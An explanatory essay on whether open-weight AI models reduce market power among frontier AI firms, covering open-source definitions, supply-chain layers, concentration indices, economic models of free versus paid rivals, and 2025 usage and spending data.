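# Whether open weights reduce concentration of power among frontier AI firms

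## What are open weights, and what would count as less concentration?

An AI model has open weights when its developer publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download. A closed model runs only on machines belonging to its developer or to hosts the developer licenses, and customers use it by sending requests to those machines. In late 2026 the most capable models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed. Most of the best open ones come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Supporters of open release think it reduces a few firms' control over an important technology, while critics think the effect is much smaller. Judging between them requires knowing exactly what a developer gives away and what kind of control is at issue.

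A language model is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start out random, so the model at first produces noise. In training, the developer feeds in text and has the model predict each next token (a word or part of one). After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved them. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts well. Further training on worked examples and on tasks with checkable answers enables it to hold a conversation or write a program. Training a model at the frontier, meaning the highest general capability of any released model, occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

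Inference is the running of the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the machine repeats the calculation for each new token of output. Somebody pays for training once, but for inference every time the model runs. A user who downloads the weights for free avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, acknowledged this in a July 2026 post for the company, where he wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good and cost nothing beyond the compute needed to run them. Much of the dispute is about how large that compute cost is.

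### What a download contains

Suppose a hospital downloads Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. The hospital can run the model without sending patient records to Moonshot, and Moonshot cannot later switch the model off or alter its behaviour. The hospital's engineers can inspect the weights and measure what happens inside the model as it runs. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further) on the hospital's own notes and keep the result. The hospital could even put the model on a server and charge others for the output. Companies that do this, such as the American firms Fireworks and Together AI, are called inference providers.

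Resale depends on the licence, though. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* points out that Moonshot attached tighter terms to K3 than to its predecessor. Alibaba put a 27-billion-parameter version of its Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter one. It is unclear how much these terms bind anyone, because no court has settled whether copyright covers weights.

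A hospital would also struggle to run K3 on its own premises. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which need 1.4 terabytes of fast memory even at half a byte each, and RedMonk judges it impractical to run locally. The hospital would most likely rent machines from a cloud company or buy the output from an inference provider. Smaller open models can run on a single server or a single graphics chip, but they are somewhat less capable.

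The law firm Mishcon de Reya defines open-weight models as ones whose parameters are public for use, inspection and fine-tuning, without the full training code or dataset. Downloaders also have to find their own chips, engineers and technical support. In a developer survey that the browser maker Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27 percent of 1,411 respondents named infrastructure or compute costs as a challenge, 24 percent named maintenance and updates, and 22 percent named a lack of specialised support. Only 17 percent said the models were not good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open AI, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate these problems.

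Downloading a model's weights also gives no claim on the next version, because the developer decides whether to release it. Meta published several generations of its Llama models, but it never released the weights of the largest, Behemoth, and in spring 2026 it launched their successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Developers do not have the same control over earlier versions, however. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, stresses that nobody can recall weights after their release.

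### Open weights and open source

People often call these models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of that term, disagrees. Ordinary software is open source if its users get the source code, the form in which a programmer would prefer to change the program, along with the right to use, study, modify and share it. When the Initiative set out to extend this definition to AI, nobody had a clear answer to what the preferred form for modifying an AI system was.

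For an AI system to count as open source, version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's definition requires the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and information about the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer need not release data that it cannot lawfully share, but must describe where all the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered that data. The same code and data requirements apply to a model marketed as having "open source weights".

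Hardly any prominent model passes this test. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that includes the recipe for its training data. Exceptions outside that list include a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its data and training code. Someone with only the weights can adapt the model, while someone who also has the code and the data recipe could build another, given enough chips.

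### The layers of the industry

A model is one product in a supply chain that also includes chips, and each stage, or layer, has its own firms.

| Layer | What it supplies | Main firms in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and inference, their memory, and the machines that make them | Nvidia, AMD and Google (design); TSMC (manufacture); SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron (memory); ASML (lithography machines) |
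| Cloud | Rented computing, including inference as a service | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; CoreWeave; Fireworks and Together AI as inference providers |
| Models | Trained models, closed or open | Closed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google. Open: Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Nvidia, Amazon |
| Software tools | Programming libraries, sites that host models, gateways that route requests among them | Nvidia, Google, Hugging Face, OpenRouter |
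| Applications | Finished products such as assistants and coding tools | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Cognition |
| Distribution | Phones, browsers, office software and social networks where the users already are | Apple, Google, Microsoft, Meta |

Google appears in every row. Nvidia sells chips and publishes open models that run on them. Amazon, which rents computing power to many AI companies, released the weights of its large model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. The frontier AI firms therefore overlap with the firms that own the layers above and below the models, and a release that hurts a company in one row may help it in another.

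### The claim and its denial

The best-known statement of the claim is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published in July after US officials floated a ban on American companies using Chinese models. The letter, which had more than 270 signatories by early August, argues that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of cloud services, chips and applications. It adds that customers who can move a model to another provider need not fear being locked into one.

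The strongest argument that open weights reduce concentration is that they let a new company start close to the frontier for free, instead of training a model at enormous cost or buying access from a firm that may also be its competitor. Many sellers can offer the same open model, so they compete its price down towards the cost of running it, and closed vendors have to compete with that price. Because nobody can take the weights back, the model remains available even if its developer changes its mind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear spreading in the industry that cheap and capable open models will turn the model layer into a commodity business, which would be disastrous for the margins of OpenAI and Anthropic. An author at Chatham House, the London policy institute, goes further and argues that wider access to the technology and its use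 is the only thing that can mitigate the concentration of power.

The argument that open weights don't reduce concentration starts from what the developer keeps. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that talk of "open" AI often overlooks how concentrated large-scale development and deployment are, and borrows expectations from open-source software that don't apply to AI. The strongest form of the objection is that the scarce resources are chips, data centres, data, skilled staff and access to users, not weights. On this view, a published model is an earlier product of those resources, and giving it away doesn't weaken their owners. It may even enrich them, since people need computing power to run the free model.

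Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration across the layers of the AI supply chain and found that the model layer is the least concentrated, and that concentration rises steeply towards chips and minerals. On this view, open weights add competition to the layer that needed it least. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) adds that a company that controls access to computing power can determine whose models compete at all.

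The list of signatories to the July letter is inconclusive. It includes Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Their support could show a broad consensus, but it is also unclear why the largest firms in the industry would endorse a plan to reduce their own power.

The two camps overlap, despite their slogans. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, writes that "meaningful openness" challenges entrenched power, and in the same passage cites an earlier version of the paper by Widder, West and Whittaker. The two positions are compatible because the effect of openness depends largely on how much the developer opens and which kind of power is at issue.

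### Four things "power" may mean

Market share is the most familiar measure of a firm's power, perhaps because it is the easiest to count. By this measure, a firm is powerful if a large part of sales or use goes through it.

A firm has power over price, as distinct from market share, if it can charge well above its costs and keep its customers. This depends on how easily customers can leave, so a vendor with most of the market may have very little of this power, and a vendor with a small share may have plenty.

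A firm also has power if it can set terms and exclude others by deciding who may use its product and for what purpose, changing the product, or withdrawing it. Brookings gives the example of OpenAI changing the access points for its GPT-3.5 model, after which hundreds of applications built on them faced costly migrations. A firm can exercise this power without raising prices. In the harsher version, which economists call foreclosure, a firm that controls a bottleneck input denies it to its rivals.

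The last kind of power is control over who can build the next frontier model. Whoever has the chips, money, data and people needed for a training run holds this power. Today's sales figures are a poor guide to it because it concerns models that do not yet exist.

An open release can change any one of these without changing another. For example, if an insurer processes claims with a closed model and an open model of similar quality appears, the insurer might threaten to switch, and the vendor might cut its price by 40 percent to keep the account. The vendor would then have less power over price but the same share of use. If a small coding company does switch, its old vendor can no longer cut it off or change the model it uses. But if the company rents its machines, their owner can now cut it off, so part of the power to set terms has passed to that owner.

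If every office in the world moved its routine work to open models, the closed vendors' share of use would collapse. But the next frontier model would still need a computing cluster that only a few organisations can afford, and the same few would still decide whether to build it. The shift might affect frontier training indirectly, because closed vendors pay for training partly out of their sales. Lost sales could reduce the number of firms able to train at the frontier, or could just as easily narrow the gaps between firms, and we can't tell which from an open release alone.

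### Measuring concentration

For market share there is a standard yardstick, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index or HHI. Take each firm's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Five equal firms score 5 × 20² = 2,000, and six score 1,667. The index squares each firm's share to give large firms disproportionate weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

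US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a threshold explained in the US Department of Justice's *Applying the Merger Guidelines*. The 1982 guidelines, the first to use the index, treated 1,000 to 1,800 as moderately concentrated, so anything below 1,000 was unconcentrated. The agencies raised these thresholds in 2010 and have since returned to the old ones.

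The index needs a unit, and for AI models the choice of unit can determine whether a market counts as concentrated. In an invented market with twelve sellers, two sell their own closed models at $12 per million tokens and ten sell open models at $1. The figures are for every 100 million tokens sold.

| | Tokens sold | Share of tokens | Spending | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 2 closed vendors | 10 million | 10% | $120 | 37.5% |
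| Each of 10 sellers of open models | 8 million | 8% | $8 | 2.5% |
| HHI of the market | | 840 | | 2,875 |

Measured by tokens, the index is 2 × 10² + 10 × 8² = 840, equivalent to about twelve equal firms, so the market is unconcentrated. Measured by spending in the same market on the same day, it is 2 × 37.5² + 10 × 2.5² = 2,875, equivalent to three or four equal firms, which an antitrust lawyer would call highly concentrated. People arguing over whether open models have dispersed power will therefore quote whichever measure supports their side.

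Suppose next that competition forces the two closed vendors to halve their price, and that nobody changes supplier. The token index stays at 840. The spending index falls to 1,960, which still counts as highly concentrated. The customers' total bill drops from $320 to $200, a large saving whose size can't be inferred from either index.

The index also depends on whether one counts sellers, developers or cloud companies. If all ten open sellers run the same model from a single developer, the token index by developer is 2 × 10² + 80² = 6,600. Despite this high figure, the developer has no power over the price if the licence is permissive, because ten competing sellers offer its model and pay it nothing. If all twelve sellers rent their machines from one cloud company, the index for that input is 10,000 both before and after the price cut.

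For reasons like these, economists warn against inferring power directly from concentration. Akimitsu reviews their warnings that a high index may mean efficient firms won customers fairly, and that defining a market too broadly gives a misleading figure. The choice of what to count can also mislead. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies the HHI to business ties between companies instead of sales, and describes the network as highly concentrated. A tenth of the companies in its model slice account for about 85 percent of the ties. But the slice has 1,204 companies, and its index is 0.036 on a scale that runs to 1. That equals 360 on the antitrust scale, which a regulator would call unconcentrated.

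### How far behind the open models are

The pressure an open model can put on a closed one depends on how good a substitute it is, and therefore on the gap in capability between them. The usual measure of this gap is the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score.

In the latest comparison, the best open-weight model was about three months behind closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index as of 3 December 2026. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model on 3 December scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open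 model came out, so any such figure depends partly on the date of measurement.

Averages over a longer period are slightly higher. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the mean lag since January at four months. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. Epoch's October 2025 estimate, still listed on its *Open-weight models* page, was around three months. These estimates use different indices, and the gap swings by a month between releases, so inferring a trend from them would be rash.

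The lag also varies with the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the lag in cyber capabilities was roughly twice the general one. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (August 2026). All of these comparisons cover only released models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their real lead in building models is longer than the lead their customers can see.

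## What does economic theory predict when a free model competes with a paid one?

If one company sells access to the best AI model and another publishes the weights of a slightly worse one, economists would work out the first company's new price with a quality ladder. This is an economic model in which everyone agrees which product is better but people differ in how much they care about quality. In this framework, a free rival can eliminate most of a vendor's profit without taking any of its customers.

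### A quality ladder with two rungs

In a simple example, each buyer has a number v between 0 and 1 that measures how much they value quality, and buyers are spread evenly over that range. A law firm that drafts merger contracts might be near 1, and someone who wants a rhyme for a birthday card might be near 0. A buyer's gain from a model is v times the model's quality, minus its price. The closed model has quality 10, and serving a buyer costs 1 in computing.

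With no alternative, a buyer pays for the closed model whenever 10v is more than the price p. The share of buyers who do so is 1 − p/10, and the vendor's profit per potential buyer is

(p − 1)(1 − p/10).

The vendor's profit peaks at p = 5.5, where 45 percent of buyers sign up and the vendor earns 4.5 × 0.45 = 2.025. The other 55 percent go without, although most of them value the model at more than the 1 it costs to serve them.

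Now an open model of quality 8 appears, with the same serving cost. Any inference provider can host it, so competition pushes its price down to 1. A buyer picks the closed model only if 10v − p is more than 8v − 1, which means that v has to exceed (p − 1)/2. The vendor's profit becomes

(p − 1)(1 − (p − 1)/2),

which peaks at p = 2. Half the buyers choose the closed model, and the vendor earns 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, about a quarter of what it earned before. If the open model had quality 4, the same steps would give a price of 4 and a profit of 1.5.

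| | No open model | Open model of quality 4 | Open model of quality 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model's price | 5.50 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| Buyers who choose the closed model | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Buyers who choose the open model | none | 25% | 37.5% |
| Closed vendor's profit | 2.025 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Closed vendor's share of use | 100% | 67% | 57% |
| Closed vendor's share of spending | 100% | 89% | 73% |

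In general, if the gap in quality is g, the closed vendor charges g/2 above cost, sells to half the buyers and earns g/4. (The exception is an open model with a quality below about 1.8, which has no effect on the closed price.) The vendor's margin therefore depends on its lead, not its absolute quality. If both models improved by 90 points, to 100 and 98, the closed vendor would still charge 2 and earn 0.5, and buyers would get all the benefit of the improvement.

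After the open model arrives, the closed vendor gains customers because it cuts its price. Its share of spending is well above its share of use, and it still earns all the profit in the market, but that profit is three quarters lower than before. Buyers' combined gain rises from about 1.0 to 3.3, an increase larger than the vendor's loss.

An open rival hardly changes how much a vendor gains by improving its model. Raising quality from 10 to 11 adds about 0.25 to profit in every column of the table. But an open rival makes it much worse for the vendor to stop improving. A monopolist that stops still earns 2.025, while a vendor with an open rival loses its whole margin once the rival catches up. Raschka's December 2026 comparison put the best open model about three months behind, so at the recent pace a closed vendor that stopped improving would keep its margin for only months.

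The vendor has to pay for training out of this profit. If a training run cost 1 on the same scale, the vendor could afford it with no open rival or with one of quality 4, but not with one of quality 8. So a good enough open model could, in principle, drive out a firm that advances the frontier. It would be odd to call that a dispersal of power if nobody took the firm's place.

The example starts from a monopoly, which makes the open model's effect look larger than it would be in the market of late 2026, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already compete. If a second closed vendor offers a model of quality 9, the leader earns only 0.376 before any open model enters. The open model of quality 8 then cuts the leader's profit by 13 percent, to 0.327, and the runner-up's by 28 percent, from 0.057 to 0.041. So an open model adds much less pressure when closed vendors are already close competitors,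 and the weaker vendor loses a larger share of its profit.

### What economists learned from Linux and Windows

The quality ladder holds quality fixed, but software usually improves as people use it. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) includes this improvement in a model of competition between Microsoft's Windows and Linux, the free operating system whose code anyone may read and improve. New buyers keep arriving, and each picks one system. A system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because users report faults and outside developers write programs for it. Windows starts out more valuable, but each additional user adds more value to Linux than to Windows. Copies of both systems cost nothing to make. As in the quality ladder, the price Microsoft can charge is the gap in value multiplied by the share of buyers who choose Linux, but here current sales change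 the future gap.

Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat found that Windows can survive however fast Linux improves, provided that Microsoft plans ahead. Many open-source enthusiasts had expected Linux to win. Microsoft charges less than would maximise its immediate profit, which keeps enough people using Windows for it to stay ahead. If Microsoft considered only current profit, Linux would eventually replace Windows. Linux has no comparable strategy because its price is already zero and nobody sets it with the future in mind. With Linux as a rival, Microsoft keeps its lead but earns less than it would as a monopolist.

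Some conditions reverse the result. If past sales lose their influence quickly enough, Microsoft may be unable to keep enough users even by giving Windows away. Buyers who commit to Linux regardless of price, such as government departments, can also push Windows out if Linux improves quickly. Microsoft is also more likely to exit if it must pay a fixed development cost in every period. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat also describe an earlier model by Bitzer, in which the risk of exit grows as the free and paid products become more alike, because prices fall below what the paid product needs to cover its costs.

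In this model, competition from Linux lowers the price of Windows and serves people who would otherwise have no system. But it also splits outside developers between two systems, which makes Windows less useful. If that loss is large enough, society as a whole does better under a Windows monopoly. It is unclear how far this result carries over to AI, where an application can often send its requests to several models.

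*Two-Sided Competition of Proprietary vs. Open Source Technology Platforms* (Economides and Katsamakas, 2006) models an operating system as a platform that people want partly for the applications that run on it. The open platform is free to users and application makers, although users may face a cost of switching to it. Applications are paid products on both the open and the proprietary platform, and production costs are zero. In this model, each application maker earns more on the open platform because the platform takes no money from users. More application makers therefore enter, and the open platform ends up with a wider variety of applications. When the platforms are equally good and the switching cost is low, the open platform also gives the highest total welfare.

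The outcome is different when an open platform competes directly with a proprietary one, and it depends heavily on who owns the applications. In the limiting case, the two platforms draw on separate groups of users with equal demand and no switching cost. If one firm owns the proprietary platform and another owns its application, the proprietary system in the model sells one third of the maximum, while the open system sells one half. The proprietary system sells less because each firm adds its own margin, and the combined price drives customers away. If a single firm owns both, it sets one price for the pair and also sells one half. Any cost of switching to the open platform then means that the integrated firm outsells the open system.

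Economides and Katsamakas concluded that the proprietary system will probably dominate. They offered this as an explanation of Microsoft's position, since Microsoft sold both Windows and Office and began with much higher demand. AI is a fairly close parallel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell applications built on their own models, so they can set one price for the combination, while a company that builds on another firm's closed model also has to pay that firm's margin.

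A closed vendor might also try to lock in its customers by making it hard for them to switch. *Lock-In Strategy in Software Competition* (Zhu and Zhou, 2012) studies this in a two-period model where customers differ in their tastes and the open-source rival can credibly commit to its future price. Zhu and Zhou found that lock-in backfires, probably because customers who expect a high price later will want a discount now, and can choose the free alternative instead. They also prove that no customer switches in the model's equilibrium, so we can't infer much about a free product's influence from a lack of switching.

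A free product may even help its paid rival. Wang, Chen and Koo (2020), in *Open to Your Rival*, modelled a market where consumers buy software and then complementary services, and each is worth more when the other is plentiful. They found that a proprietary firm in such a market can gain from an open-source competitor. That possibility matters for companies that sell both models and complementary services.

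### Where AI breaks the assumptions

In the operating-system models, an extra copy costs nothing to make. An AI model costs money every time it runs, and different sellers may face different costs. In the quality-ladder example with an open model of quality 8, if inference providers run the open model inefficiently, at a cost of 2 per buyer instead of 1, the closed vendor's best price is 2.50. Three quarters of buyers then choose the closed model, the vendor earns 1.125, and nobody uses the open model. Even so, the closed price is less than half of what it would be without the open model, because at any higher price some buyers would switch to it.

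By contrast, if inference providers could run the open model for 0.5, the closed vendor would charge 1.75, keep 37.5 percent of buyers and earn only 0.28. The pressure an open model exerts therefore depends partly on the price of computing, which the publisher of the weights may not control. The open model's share of use may greatly understate that pressure.

The older theories also treat the free rival as making almost no strategic choices. Volunteers and sponsoring companies keep improving Linux, and its price always stays at zero. An open AI model, however, depends on its developer for the next version. People who fine-tune the current version can share their results, but they cannot patch its successor as a programmer might patch Linux. Developers of open models can therefore plan ahead, as Microsoft did, and may profit from releases by selling something else, such as chips or cloud services.

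This weakens the commitment Zhu and Zhou rely on. Competition among hosts holds down the price of a released version, but not the price of the next one. If models become obsolete within months, a customer who adopts an open model is counting on the developer's future releases, so the risk that a closed vendor will raise prices later looks like less of a disadvantage.

Obsolescence also affects the closed vendor's pricing. Microsoft's strategy of charging less now to protect its lead works because a Windows user today makes Windows more valuable for years. A customer's use of an AI model probably adds to its value for a much shorter time, so low introductory prices would give the vendor a less lasting advantage, unless customers learn something from using the model that they can't apply to other models.

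### When the developer chooses how open to be

In more recent theories, firms choose how open to make their models. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game between a generalist, which has a general-purpose model, and a specialist, which fine-tunes that model for a particular field. The two first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then picks a level of openness between 0 and 1, and the specialist decides how much to invest in improving the model. Greater openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist but shifts the cost of running the model from the generalist to the specialist. The generalist gains reputation from an open release but loses income from charging for access.

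Without regulation, the generalist in Qiu and colleagues' model tends to keep a strong model closed, because it can earn enough from subscriptions without a specialist's help. It partly opens a weak model so that specialists will find it worth improving. If this is right, the gap between open and closed models partly reflects what companies choose to release, and a company may offer a weaker open model only because it has no stronger one to sell.

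Qiu and colleagues then add a regulator that sets a threshold for counting as open source and a penalty for models below it, loosely following the EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models. The quality of the base model determines which of these has a large effect on what the generalist releases. A rule that leads the owner of a mediocre model to open it may therefore have no effect on the owner of a frontier model.

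*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what customers learn. The November 2026 version of its economic model has two periods and three companies. An incumbent developer sells access to an AI model, and a deployer adapts that model and sells the resulting product to users. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing AI model for a low fee, and the deployer chooses between the two. Both AI models are equally capable, so the choice depends only on fees and the cost of adaptation.

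The incumbent begins by choosing a high or a low fee, w, and a level of openness, η. Openness covers weights, documentation, tools and licence terms, all of which make the model easier to adapt. If the deployer earns θ for each unit of use and c measures how hard adaptation is, the deployer's best effort in the first period is

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c.

A more open model or a lower fee leads to more adaptation, which gives a better product and more use. Use also teaches the deployer how this particular model behaves, and a parameter k measures how strongly that experience cuts the cost of adapting the same model again. But openness has a drawback for the incumbent, because published tools and code also make the entrant's model easier to adapt. At equal second-period fees, the deployer stays with the incumbent only if

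kQ ≥ η,

that is, if what it has learned privately is worth at least as much as what the incumbent has given to everybody.

The incumbent has three strategies worth considering, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that the deployer will leave. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but restricts openness enough to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, so the deployer uses the model heavily and learns a great deal. The incumbent can then be more open without losing the deployer. Dominate works much like Microsoft's low pricing in the Windows model, except that the low price builds the customer's know-how instead of a base of users.

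The authors' main illustration has θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 or 0.5, and openness between 0 and 1.5. Their formulas then give these outcomes at three learning rates:

| Learning rate k | Strategy | First fee | Openness | First-period effort | Second-period effort | Second-period supplier | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 14.06 | Entrant | 154 |
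| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.50 | Incumbent | 56 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 13.55 | Incumbent | 159 |

Welfare here is the sum of all three companies' profits and the users' gain. The switch from Harvest to Defend comes at a learning rate of about 0.19, and the switch to Dominate at about 0.24. Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning gets stronger. High openness alone doesn't show whether an incumbent has given up on keeping its customers or is confident that they will stay.

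Xu and colleagues also model a merger between the incumbent and the deployer. The deployer no longer pays the incumbent a fee, so the merged firm adapts the model more. Common ownership also removes a margin in the older work on platforms, but in Xu and colleagues' main version the merged firm cannot switch to the entrant. The merger raises welfare when learning is strong and can lower it when learning is weak.

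### The openness trap

If a government requires every developer to be fully open, the incumbent in the model can no longer keep the deployer, because the public know-how for adapting the entrant's model outweighs the deployer's private experience. With no future business to protect, the incumbent follows the Harvest strategy, whatever it did before, and charges the high fee immediately.

The mandate raises welfare from 56 to 154 at a learning rate of 0.20, but lowers it from 159 to 154 at 0.26. In the second case, the incumbent was already almost fully open, so the mandate adds very little openness, while the incumbent raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer then cuts its first-period effort from 5.42 to 3.13, and the small gain in the second period doesn't make up for it. Xu and colleagues call this the openness trap, in which a rule meant to help the companies that build on a model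 leaves society worse off because the developer responds by raising its price.

The trap can occur in the model, but only under narrow conditions in this illustration. The formulas imply that the mandate lowers welfare only at learning rates between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the paper's range, and the loss peaks at just under 9 percent. Wherever the incumbent would have chosen to Defend, the mandate more than doubles welfare. Citing the trap as an argument against open weights in general would therefore rely on the least typical part of the result.

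The trap also disappears under fairly modest changes to the assumptions. In the main version, everything the deployer learns is useless with another model. Xu and colleagues relax this by letting some of the experience also cut the cost of adapting the entrant's model. In their illustration, the trap vanishes once this spillover has a strength of about 0.005, less than a fiftieth of the learning rate at which the trap occurs. A team that has spent a year testing and prompting one model would probably keep at least that much of an advantage with the next, although nobody has measured the figure.

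The trap also depends on how much the incumbent's disclosures help its rival and on running costs. If the disclosures help only two thirds as much as in the main version, no learning rate in the range studied produces a loss. In a variant with a slightly lower high fee, a running cost of 0.25 per unit of use (a twentieth of the deployer's revenue) turns the loss at a learning rate of 0.26 into a gain, although losses remain at somewhat higher rates.

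Entry costs can strengthen or weaken the case for an openness mandate. If they are small, a mandate may do harm in a wider range of cases, because society now bears an entry cost that the incumbent's strategy would have avoided. If they are moderate, the incumbent's best plan in the main illustration is to be just closed enough to make entry unprofitable and then charge a monopoly fee. A mandate prevents this, and welfare rises even after subtracting the cost of entry.

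For open weights, the most important assumption in Xu and colleagues' model seems to be that the deployer always buys access from the developer. They have in mind a company like Alibaba, which publishes Qwen models and also sells hosted access to them. They leave out customers who run the weights themselves and inference providers who compete to host them, but in the quality ladder, competition among hosts keeps the open model's price at cost. If a mandate made a developer publish its weights under a permissive licence, other companies could sell the same model for little more than the cost of computing, and the developer would struggle to charge the high fee that causes the trap. The argument applies better to rules that require documentation and tools without the weights, or to weights released under a licence that forbids resale.

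## How much are open models used, and who gets the money?

In 2025 customers often bought closed models that were both worse and more expensive than open ones, which never happens in the quality ladder. By late 2026 much of the traffic that outsiders can observe had moved to open models, but most of the money still went to vendors of closed models.

Outsiders observe this market mainly through gateways, services that pass a customer's requests on to whichever model the customer picks. OpenAI knows how much it sells but not what its customers buy elsewhere, and a company that hosts open models doesn't know what its customers spend on closed ones. A gateway has records of the requests it passes to both kinds of model. OpenRouter, the best-known gateway, served over 4 million developers and offered more than 500 models in November 2025. Developers pay it a 5.5 percent markup to reach all of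 those models through one connection.

### The market in 2025

Nagle and Yue found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025) that closed models had about 80 percent of the tokens and 96 percent of the revenue on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models cost about six times as much per token as open ones on average. In the week of 14 September, customers spent $2.7 million on Anthropic's models and $76,000 on models from DeepSeek, the open developer whose models earned the most. DeepSeek probably didn't receive all of that, since sixteen companies sold access to its V3 model.

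Quality explains only part of the difference. The open models scored about 90 percent as high as the closed ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. When Nagle and Yue adjusted for price and benchmark scores, open models were still used 63 to 88 percent less than closed ones. The estimate is not statistically significant in some versions of the regression, though it stays large.

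In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) added records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, whose customers are more likely to be established companies. They found that open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark performance. The number of inference providers on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mostly because new companies arrived to host open models. In the quality ladder, this kind of entry holds an open model's price near cost. The process was incomplete, however, because hosts charged quite different prices for the same open model. Faster hosts charged more, but Demirer and colleagues thought the spread was too wide for differences in service to explain easily.

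In any given month, more than half of firms used a single model, and most of the rest sent over 90 percent of their traffic to one. Demirer and colleagues took this to mean that firms were trying other models without coming to rely on them.

The two studies report different shares of use for open models, even though both used OpenRouter data. Nagle and Yue's weekly figures range from 15 to 30 percent of tokens. Demirer and colleagues describe a rise from 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then a fall to 25 percent in December after xAI, the maker of Grok, released a popular coding model. But they also write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30 percent throughout, which contradicts those figures. The teams may have classified models or treated free use differently. A gap of 15 points or more between two careful studies of the same gateway is a reason not to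 read much into small changes in any of these series.

### A $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue tried to estimate the cost of customers' reluctance to use open models. They called a closed model "dominated" if, in the same week, some open model scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75 percent to 67 on GPQA and by 52 to 46 on a coding test, and it cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. Customers still used GPT-4.1 far more.

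They then simulated what would happen if every user of a dominated model switched to an open model that beat it. They repeated this with four benchmarks and with three rules for choosing the replacement: the best performer, the cheapest, or the best value. Total spending on OpenRouter fell by between 57 and 80 percent, with a median of 70.6 percent. To extend this to the whole market, they started from a survey-based estimate that companies would spend $35.1 billion on model access in 2025, and multiplied:

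$35.1 billion × 0.706 = $24.8 billion.

The largest of the three market estimates was $60.4 billion, which gives savings of up to $48.3 billion. All of these figures assume that a gateway with at most about 1 percent of the market is representative of the rest.

The definition of "dominated" covers only list price and test scores. Suppose a bank has spent six months testing GPT-4.1 on its loan documents and has a contract that makes the vendor liable for certain failures. Qwen dominates GPT-4.1 by Nagle and Yue's definition, but the bank may have good reason to keep using GPT-4.1. Nagle and Yue list switching costs, legal recourse, security and aspects of quality that benchmarks miss as possible reasons to stay. They also list some that look more like mistakes, such as the belief that using an open model exposes a company's data to its competitors. They couldn't tell how much each reason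 contributes. If most customers are like the bank, much of the $24.8 billion isn't a saving.

The simulation also assumes, often wrongly, that the replacement would need the same number of tokens to do the same work. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares Moonshot's Kimi K3 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3's list prices were 30 percent of Fable 5's, but running K3 through a standard set of tests cost 43 percent as much. K3 produced about 130 million tokens on those tests, while the median model produced 63 million.

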